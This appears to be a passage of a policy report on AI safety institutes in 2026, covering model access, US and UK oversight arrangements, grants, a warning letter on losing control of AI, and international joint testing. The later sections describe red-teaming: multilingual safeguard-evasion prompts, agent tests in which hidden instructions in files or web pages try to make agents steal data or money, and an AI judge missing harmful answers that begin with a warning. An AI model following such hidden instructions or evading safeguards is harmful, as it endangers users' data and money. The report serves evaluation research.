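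The restriction had been public for 17 days when it was removed. Companies could then share models again but did not have to. At least one company, OpenAI, did so within about a month, giving UK AISI access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November.

Narayan's success shows that good relations between governments can restore access quickly. But the institute regained access through a political decision in Washington, and another one could take it away. A memorandum between London and a company in San Francisco could not have prevented the September request. A country that depends on foreign models also needs an understanding with the foreign government, ideally one that lets the two countries' testers work at the same time. UK AISI needed only four days for its November test, so a parallel review would not have delayed the American one for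 long.

### CAISI's part in the American framework

The idea that the US government should see new models first had a formal basis by then. President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It set up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

1. Senior officials develop secret benchmarks for cyber capability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
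2. A developer can ask the government whether its model meets the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
4. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

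CAISI's role comes through its parent agency, NIST. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, the director of NIST is one of the officials who must develop the benchmarks and the threshold. CAISI is the part of NIST that tests frontier models, so it is the natural place for that technical work. But the NSA director makes the decision on each model. The process also covers only cyber capability, while CAISI's mandate includes biological and chemical weapons.

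The Department of Commerce had described CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing. Companies with the most capable cyber models now also have to satisfy an intelligence agency. The agency's involvement gives testers more secret knowledge to draw on and makes the public less likely to see the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA because its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres working under government contract assess the standards, since they already have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because none exist. UK AISI could then find out whether a foreign government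 body can qualify.

Trusted partners get a covered model before the public does. An institute outside that group has to test the model during the government's 30 days, or between the partners' access and the public release. If the developer leaves no gap, the institute gets the model on the same day as everyone else.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the date companies would start. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

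The government considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days. The order also rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out. Mondaq's legal commentary *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* nevertheless expects participation to be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and may attract national security scrutiny. The June export controls support that view. The Department of Commerce, which issued them, also houses CAISI, so a developer has reason to wonder whether what it tells CAISI's testers could reach the officials who restrict exports.

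### The case for a legal power

The Commons committee, whose members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, published its report on 18 November 2026. Five weeks earlier, it had called Henry de Zoete and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised UK AISI's work as invaluable but found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It said Britain lacks, among other things, statutory powers for access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a release. The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps and argued that a government answerable to Parliament should decide how much risk is acceptable.

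If UK AISI could demand a model but nobody could act on the findings, a company might hand over the model, disagree with the findings and release it anyway. A power to stop a release would be dangerous without access to the model, because ministers would have to rely on the company's own tests. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes to solve this by turning the institute into an independent regulator. That raises the questions about combining advice and enforcement that any government faces when it designs an institute.

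A legal power to require access would also deal with selective sharing. Suppose a company develops ten models and withholds the two that worry it most. If only those two have a dangerous ability, the institute will test the other eight and report that it found nothing. Better test methods would not reveal the problem.

But the law would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledged, companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still make access a condition of selling a model to British customers. In September, such a rule would have left Anthropic facing both a British law and an American request. It could have met both by delaying its British launch until the US review was over. UK AISI would then have seen the model before British customers did, but after American customers. Anthropic could also have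 decided not to launch in Britain at all.

### The government's position

British ministers moved towards intervention during the autumn of 2026 but did not propose a power to access companies' models. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico published its story about the White House the next day.

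At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument is also irrelevant to an institute, because the models it needs to test come from abroad.

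In October Narayan prepared a speech warning that frontier companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned to announce changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but would not give UK AISI a right to see companies' models.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. In the announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asks the companies to be transparent and offers them UK AISI's help with evaluation. The institute had also warned him in a letter that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government is relying on persuasion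 at home while it seeks common rules through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. International rules would avoid subjecting companies to conflicting demands from two governments, but the Trump administration has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

### Whether voluntary access brings more candour

Supporters of the voluntary approach argue that a law would give an institute access to models but make developers less open about them. A developer's engineers know which safeguards they doubt and which strange results they haven't explained, and they are more likely to tell a tester who can't punish the company. If the tester can fine the company, lawyers will check each answer, and the company will hand over only what the law requires. Rules also take time to change, while engineers and testers can agree in an afternoon to try something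 new.

UK AISI's record gives this some support. It has no power to compel companies, but they have given it access to unreleased models with the safeguards off, which is more than many regulators would think to ask for. Araujo and colleagues also expected institutes that don't regulate to find cooperation easier. But nobody has a fair comparison, since the EU's enforcement powers are only four months old and candour is hard to measure from outside, where a company may appear open because it has chosen what to share.

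In the United States, the aviation regulator keeps its powers, and pilots still volunteer reports of their own mistakes. They report in confidence to a scheme that the space agency NASA runs, and the regulator offers them limited protection from penalties. A law on AI could do something similar. It could require access to every model above a set level of capability, for a fixed time, and bar a regulator from basing a fine on anything extra that a company volunteers to the institute. The protection should not cover concealing a serious incident, or companies could use it to escape responsibility.

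With that design, the case for candour supports protecting voluntary disclosures, but is a much weaker reason to let access depend on companies' goodwill. The design doesn't solve the problem of foreign governments, and developers might still leave a small country's market rather than comply.

### Dependence on industry

An institute that relies on a few companies has a motive to avoid offending them. It might soften the wording of a report, drop a test that a developer dislikes, or delay publishing until after a launch. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of valuable companies. This exposes it to capture, in which the companies come to shape the body that is supposed to check them. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from stronger rules, but the institutes clearly do need the same companies'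 models.

Staff moves between government and AI companies add to the concern. Early on, UK AISI recruited from frontier companies because few other people had the skills. In a letter of 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's new role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. ARIA is separate from UK AISI, but the same question applies to testers who have seen several companies' unreleased models and then go to work for one of them.

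The institute's defenders can point out that taxpayers fund it, so no developer can cut its budget. It has also published results that companies would not have chosen to publish, including how quickly its staff broke GPT-5.5's safeguards and which companies' models had attacked real targets during its tests. It can test open-weight models after release without asking anyone, which also gives it some independence.

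These replies show that companies don't control everything the institute publishes, but they can't show what it left out. An institute could make this easier to judge by publishing which models it asked for, which it received, when each arrived and what kind of access it got. De Zoete made a start by acknowledging that the institute lacked Mythos 5.1. Conflict-of-interest rules would also help, such as a waiting period before testers can join a company whose models they have examined.

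An institute has some bargaining power when several companies supply it with models, because a company that refuses access while its rivals allow it will have to explain why. This worked less well in September 2026, when the American government made the same request to two leading companies at once.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to hosting independent evaluators. The evaluators would be "embedded" in the companies with "employee-like" privileges and would see models before deployment. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of this work, and that limits on information and time raise doubts about its quality.

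An evaluator with the same access as an employee could learn things that an institute usually can't, such as how a company uses a model internally months before its release. This matters more as AI takes over more of the companies' own research. But the company chooses which evaluators to admit and, in some arrangements, pays them.

A case in November 2026 showed the limits of inside access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, examined internal data at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This is a serious reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the danger. But METR could still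 disclose that it had seen more than it could publish, which a company's own report might not have done. Byrne raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham answered that he was talking to the companies directly and that even they were becoming worried about the pace of development.

| | UK AISI | US federal testers | Embedded evaluators |
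|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows access | The developer, if its home government doesn't object | The developer, under a voluntary framework | The developer |
| What they can see | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Models with advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days | Models before deployment, with privileges like an employee's |
| Who pays | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | The developer, in some arrangements |
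| What the public learns | The institute's published reports | Little, because the benchmarks are classified and the framework is secret | Disputed between companies and evaluators |

An institute can compare rival companies' models and draw on secret information, while an evaluator embedded in one company can follow its model throughout development. The two could work together if companies let the evaluators share their findings with the institute, subject to rules on trade secrets. Burnham suggested on 30 November that independent experts might work inside the companies, but he did not say whether UK AISI would choose them or supply its own staff.

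RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the security researchers who use models to defend systems. A government that claims the right to see a model first can therefore delay others who would make it safer. The American framework builds in this delay by putting federal testing before access for trusted partners.

Some American states are making outside checks less dependent on the companies' consent. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have their assessments of catastrophic risk independently audited every year. California has created an official status for verification organisations, which check whether AI systems meet set criteria, but does not oblige anyone to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organisations. Kalkar and colleagues note that in many of these laws and bills,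 legislators acknowledge a shortage of standards for judging either AI systems or the organisations that check them.

Congress has similar proposals. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months. A discussion draft from June would give most of the licensing to CAISI. If Congress adopted the draft, CAISI would no longer need to examine every model itself, but it would have to judge whether the companies' examiners were independent and competent. It would then need access to the examiners' evidence as well as to the models.

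## Working with universities, the rest of government and the public

An institute gets the models it tests from companies, but it needs people outside industry for much of its other work. Universities employ many of the researchers who could fix the problems its tests uncover. Security agencies know what real attackers do, and ministers can act on a finding in ways the institute can't. The public pays for the work and lives with the risks, but has few ways to influence either.

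### Grants to universities and non-profits

The British government has announced three main grant programmes for UK AISI since 2024.

| Programme | Announced | Opening budget | Size of a grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 in the first round | How society and its infrastructure can cope with AI |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | Up to £200,000 | Safeguards, control, alignment, resilience |
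| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment and control |

The UK AI Security Institute says on its website that its grant funding is more than £15 million. The largest programme, the Alignment Project, had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. Partners supply part of this money, so the programme budgets don't add up to what the institute itself spends. Amazon's cloud business also offered computing time, which matters because many university groups can't afford to run large experiments.

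Two AI companies whose models UK AISI tests also help to pay for its grants. Anthropic backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. The institute can limit this conflict of interest by keeping donors out of project selection. A grant-holder's results could still embarrass a donor, so the institute should promise applicants in advance that they can publish such results.

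It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its findings, since the first awards are only ten months old and academic research usually takes longer. The older programmes should have more results, but the institute describes its grants mainly by the amount of money rather than by what the research found. A public list of each grant's papers, tools and failures would let outsiders judge whether the money was well spent.

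### Shared tools and staff

UK AISI gives universities its testing software, Inspect, and receives some work in return. It built Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, with the London non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Other researchers contribute their own tests. This saves the institute labour, although somebody still has to check the contributions.

People can also work for both an institute and a university. Chris Summerfield, one of the institute's research directors, leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford. This makes recruitment easier, because academics don't have to give up their research groups to work for the government. But someone who has seen an unreleased model fail a test may have to keep that secret, even from students working on the same problem.

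### What became of the American consortium

In February 2024 the US Department of Commerce launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium to involve outside groups in the institute's work. It had more than 200 members, including companies, universities, non-profits and local governments. Members signed cooperative research agreements with NIST. These agreements allow a federal laboratory to share staff and equipment with its partners but not to pay them. Working groups covered subjects such as capability testing, attacks on safeguards and the labelling of AI-made content.

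The consortium had lost much of its original purpose by the time the institute was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills expected of them, and that asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". When Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI that June, he gave the consortium no role in his list of the centre's tasks.

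Universities and charities had joined the consortium to work on one set of problems, and the agency could replace those problems by rewriting the agreement. A grant protects a research group better, because the group has a budget and a defined project until the grant ends. A consortium reaches many more organisations for the same money, so a government might reasonably want both. It should then let consortium members help set the programme of work, because otherwise they have little reason to stay when the programme changes.

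### From a cyber test to advice

A finding's path through government is easiest to trace in cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it already knew how realistic the defences were when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through them. UK AISI finished testing that model on 13 November 2026 and published the result on 1 December. The NCSC then told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

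The decision then passes to thousands of businesses, hospitals and councils, which may not have the money to act. Ministers can encourage them to act. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that UK AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The warning closely matches what the institute had found, but ministers also receive intelligence reports, so the test may have been only one of their reasons for writing.

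In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release and that this had helped to identify risks, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister gave no example in that answer, so the claim is hard to assess.

The government was slower to check its own defences. In late November an attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. His office then announced a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, more than seven months after ministers had warned businesses. The government also promised to review whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for services such as energy and health, should cover government services too.

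Testers also receive information in return. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. An institute could use reports like these to check whether criminals are using the abilities it sees in tests. The comparison is weaker evidence of a rise in attacks than it sounds, because Burnham gave no totals, and reports also rise when victims get better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

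Some findings reach decision-makers through institute staff who also hold advisory posts. In May 2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said she was kept awake at night by how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that have to respond. She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Someone with two such posts can take a result to the people who need it without waiting for a report to pass through several layers of officials. But outsiders then can't easily trace which finding led to which decision, and the institute may lose this access when that person leaves.

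### The letter of 29 November 2026

UK AISI's leaders wrote to Burnham about a risk that is much harder to test than cyber attacks. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, told him that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

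Their main judgement, about which they said they "remain highly uncertain", was that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", possibly with serious harm. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

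The letter also cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete by itself is doubling ever faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). This is good evidence that one dangerous ability is growing quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can take over AI research, which needs different skills, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. AI companies hold much of the evidence on that question.

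News reports made the letter sound firmer than it was. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes to the institute the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham says those words himself, between two quotations from the letter.

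The conclusion about late evidence is awkward for officials used to waiting for proof. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, ministers have to decide in advance how to respond to each warning sign. For instance, they could agree on what to do if a leading company told the institute that AI was doing most of the company's research. Such a plan takes little effort to prepare and would still be useful if the acceleration never came.

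### Burnham's answer

Burnham answered in public the next day. He read two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, and asked the institute to publish the whole letter that afternoon. That evening his office released a further two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. The principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The institute has to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Burnham also pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools,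 hospitals and councils, but the announcement did not give the institute's share.

The letter probably did not change his mind by itself. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated, and he told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. The letter seems to have put on record a view that was already forming in Downing Street. That has some value, because ministers can't later claim that nobody warned them.

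The cabinet committee is the most useful part of the answer for the institute, since the institute can take its next serious finding there. The four principles will take longer. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit he will host in November 2027, but he announced nothing that would immediately give the institute more information from companies. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that on 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyber attacks. This may be sensible advice, but the letter was mainly about a different danger.

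### Private advice and public reports

Officials often speak more bluntly in private. A tester may suspect that a company is hiding a problem before there is enough evidence to say so publicly, and a minister should hear about that suspicion. Publishing some findings would also help attackers. But if all the advice is private, neither Parliament nor voters can tell whether ministers followed it.

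Burnham chose to publish the November letter. A prime minister who disliked its conclusion could have kept it private, and the institute, as part of the government, would have found it hard to object. The prospect of publication may also affect the wording. De Zoete and Burnikell had good scientific reasons to stress their uncertainty, but readers can't know whether they were more definite in conversation.

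Parliament should be able to find out more than the institute publishes, perhaps in closed sessions. It has not always found this easy. In February 2025 Kyle, as technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and that nobody had confirmed one until that week. Two months is a long delay because the institute estimates that some AI abilities double in under five months. The committee held a hearing with de Zoete in October.

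### Who gets a hearing

Complaints about exclusion date back to the British institute's launch. Days before it opened at the 2023 Bletchley summit, more than 100 unions, charities and experts signed an open letter arguing that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities AI would affect most. The government replied that its guests included civil society as well as companies and academics. Some campaigners attended, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which later objected when UK AISI dropped bias from its focus.

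The American institute invited anyone to comment on its draft guidance, but this process favours people with the time and knowledge to respond to a technical document. A nurse whose hospital is about to adopt an AI system is unlikely to reply. Those who commented on the drafts on misuse and benchmarks included a trade association, an advocacy group and Princeton researchers.

UK AISI describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". This amounts to answering its critics that the institute supplies the science and elected ministers speak for the public. That is reasonable for technical questions, since a public meeting can't decide how many attempts a model should get at a task. It is less convincing for choosing which harms to study first, because that depends on what people fear and what they will tolerate, and testers have no special authority on either.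 When Burnham explained where his November statement had come from, he named the institute, the AI companies and other leaders.

Rost applies six tests from political theory to six ways of governing AI, one of which is UK AISI's testing before release. Two of the tests directly concern the public: whether people can understand and accept the reasons for a decision, and whether they can challenge decisions that affect them. Across the six cases, these two came under strain more consistently than the tests of the ability to correct a system or to withstand shocks. The ratings are Rost's own judgements, and he presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

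An institute could ask a panel of citizens and civil society groups to comment on its priorities each year, and reply in writing. This would give people a way to challenge its decisions, whereas publishing more would only help explain them. The panel would not need access to secret results, and the testers would keep control of their methods.

### What to publish, when and on whose signature

An institute that settles these questions before it has an embarrassing result will find it easier to resist pressure afterwards. Different findings need different rules, and a government could start from these:

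| Finding | Who hears first | What the public gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way round a model's safeguards | The developer | How long it took and how much it unlocked, without the method | After the fix, or at a fixed deadline |
| A dangerous ability in an unreleased model | The developer and security agencies | The result and test conditions, without attack details | By the day of release |
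| A dangerous ability in an open-weight model | Security agencies | The same | Within days, since anyone can already use the model |
| Harm to an outside system during a test | The system's owner | What happened and what the institute changed | Once the owner has secured the system |
| A warning to ministers | Ministers | The conclusion and how certain it is | Within a set period, such as three months |

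The deadlines matter most when someone gains from delay. A developer may always want another week to work on a fix, and a minister may prefer to wait until after a summit.

Someone inside government also has to approve each report. A minister with this power can hold back a report that upsets an ally or a large investor. If the director decides alone, the institute may publish a detail that only an intelligence agency would recognise as dangerous. The best compromise is for the director to decide after giving security agencies a few days to ask for specific cuts. Ministers would see the report shortly before publication but could not change it.

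Britain's rules for official statistics are a model for how an institute could publish its findings. Senior statisticians decide what to release and when, and ministers can see the figures no more than 24 hours early. Ministers would sometimes need to see an institute's findings earlier than that, because departments may have to prepare a response. If a minister blocks a report on security grounds, the director should be free to tell Parliament that the report exists.

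## Helping other countries build their own capacity

Few governments can check UK AISI's published results, and fewer can test the models it tested on the problems that worry their own citizens. Better-equipped institutes can help, but officials call almost any such help "capacity building", from a two-day workshop to taking part in running a test.

### Four kinds of help

Suppose a health ministry in a country without an AI safety institute wants to know whether a popular chatbot gives safe medical advice in the local language. An established institute could train the ministry's staff to design tests and interpret results. It could share tools such as Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. It could arrange access to the model and pay for the computing power to run it thousands of times. It could also share authority by letting the ministry decide which harms to look for, what counts as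 a failure and what to publish.

Training and tools are the easiest to offer because they cost relatively little. Computing power is expensive, and sharing a closed model before release requires the developer's consent. Giving a partner authority costs no money, but the established institute has to accept choices it wouldn't have made itself. For example, the ministry may want to spend the whole test on malaria and pregnancy when the institute would rather study cyber attacks.

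A country that gets only one kind of help, such as training or computing time, may still struggle to test AI models on its own. Trained staff who can't run a model have to work from results that someone else produced. Free computing credits let a ministry test a chatbot, but they may run out before the developer updates it.

### The Network's members and priorities

Much of the institutes' shared work goes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Commission launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

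Inclusion comes closest to capacity building. Members planned to share information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", and hoped to "increase the capacity for a diverse range of actors to participate" in AI safety. This covers tools and perhaps training, but the members made no commitment on computing power or access to models. A country can also participate in a test without deciding anything about it. Delegates at the launch also pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

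In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, said the network would focus on "supporting partners to develop rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The announcement did not include a budget for this support or the number of partners.

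The Network completed its first guide to best practice around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's abilities and keeping logs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes a paper by the French institute on what to do when time, staff and computing power are short. A new institute with a handful of staff could immediately use its advice, which is to work out first which decision a test will inform, then run a quick, light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile.

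The membership in July 2026 was the same as at the launch 20 months earlier. Kenya was still the only African member. India has its own institute but was not a member.

### China and a rival organisation

China is also outside the Network and is building its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ethiopia was among the founding members, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

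WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. This purpose is much wider than the Network's focus on measurement, and Xinhua mentions no plans for joint tests. It is too early to know whether members will get practical help. But WAICO started with nearly three times as many members as the Network, and a government that wants a say in AI governance may find it easier to join.

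The split also affects testing. UK AISI and CAISI both test Chinese open-weight models, but the Network gives them no regular way to compare their results with those of Chinese testers, who may know the models better.

### Three joint testing exercises

The Network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests. Members ran them more to learn how to test together than to find out how particular models scored.

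| Exercise | Leads | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | The safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, plus cyber tests | Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English |
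| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | AI agents' handling of fraud and private data in nine languages, plus cyber tests | Even the better agent acted safely in fewer than half the tasks on average |

The first exercise was a "proof of concept", according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The three leads used an open model, so they didn't have to negotiate access. Other members contributed ideas, but the published account doesn't record who did what.

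### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, involved many more people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model and people who knew the language then assessed whether the answers were acceptable.

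Human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Attempts to get around safeguards worked best, especially outside English. Privacy protection was weaker in English, though, which scored about 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below it on the other.

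The AI judge often failed to flag answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it included a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

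Canada's reviewers found that one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, although its copyright in Canada had expired in 2016. Copying the poem is legal there, so a model that helps has done nothing wrong. An institute that translates another country's test can therefore end up judging models by that country's law. Other weaknesses of the exercise included having few reviewers for most languages and running each test only once.

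### Agents, fraud and cyber attacks

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents. Each agent got about 156 tasks per language and a set of simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group of tasks was innocent but easy to mishandle, such as sending information to a person who shared a name with several others.

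The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These rates are lower than those in the February exercise, though the models and tasks were different. They reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent that did not complete a harmless task failed the test.

That mixture nearly produced a misleading result in Farsi. When a user's harmless request led an agent to a hidden malicious instruction, both agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts examined what the agents had done and concluded that the agents were probably just worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. The analysts expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. The AI Security Institute similarly concluded from the exercise that evaluators should study an agent's steps as closely as its final result.

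For the cyber tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones changed the results. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, unlike in UK AISI's later tests of stronger models. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. Agents ran into these faults in 13% to 40% of failed attempts, depending on the model. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. New institutes can learn from this to check their test environments for faults before attributing failures to a model.

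### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the three exercises to see which institutes had held authority over them. They created one record for each institute in each exercise. There are 29 records rather than 30 because the United States, one of the ten members, did not take part in the third exercise.

The study distinguishes two kinds of authority. Design authority is control over what a test contains. An institute has the stronger form if it sets the framework, for example by deciding which harms count and how to score the answers, and the weaker form if it contributes tasks or data to a framework someone else set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. The published reports contain little about contracts, so Adan and colleagues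 judged an institute's infrastructure authority in the exercises by whether and how it had run models.

| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or added something new to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and UK | All three | All three | All three |
| US | November 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 |
| Japan | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
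| Australia | None | February and July 2025 | February and July 2025 |
| France | None | July 2025 | February and July 2025 |
| South Korea | None | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| EU AI Office | None | July 2025 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |
| Kenya | None | None | July 2025 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other participants often either designed tests or ran them, but not both. In July 2025 the EU AI Office ran cyber tests that others had designed, while Kenya designed tasks that Singapore ran. Australia, France and South Korea each helped design that exercise and also ran tests of their own.

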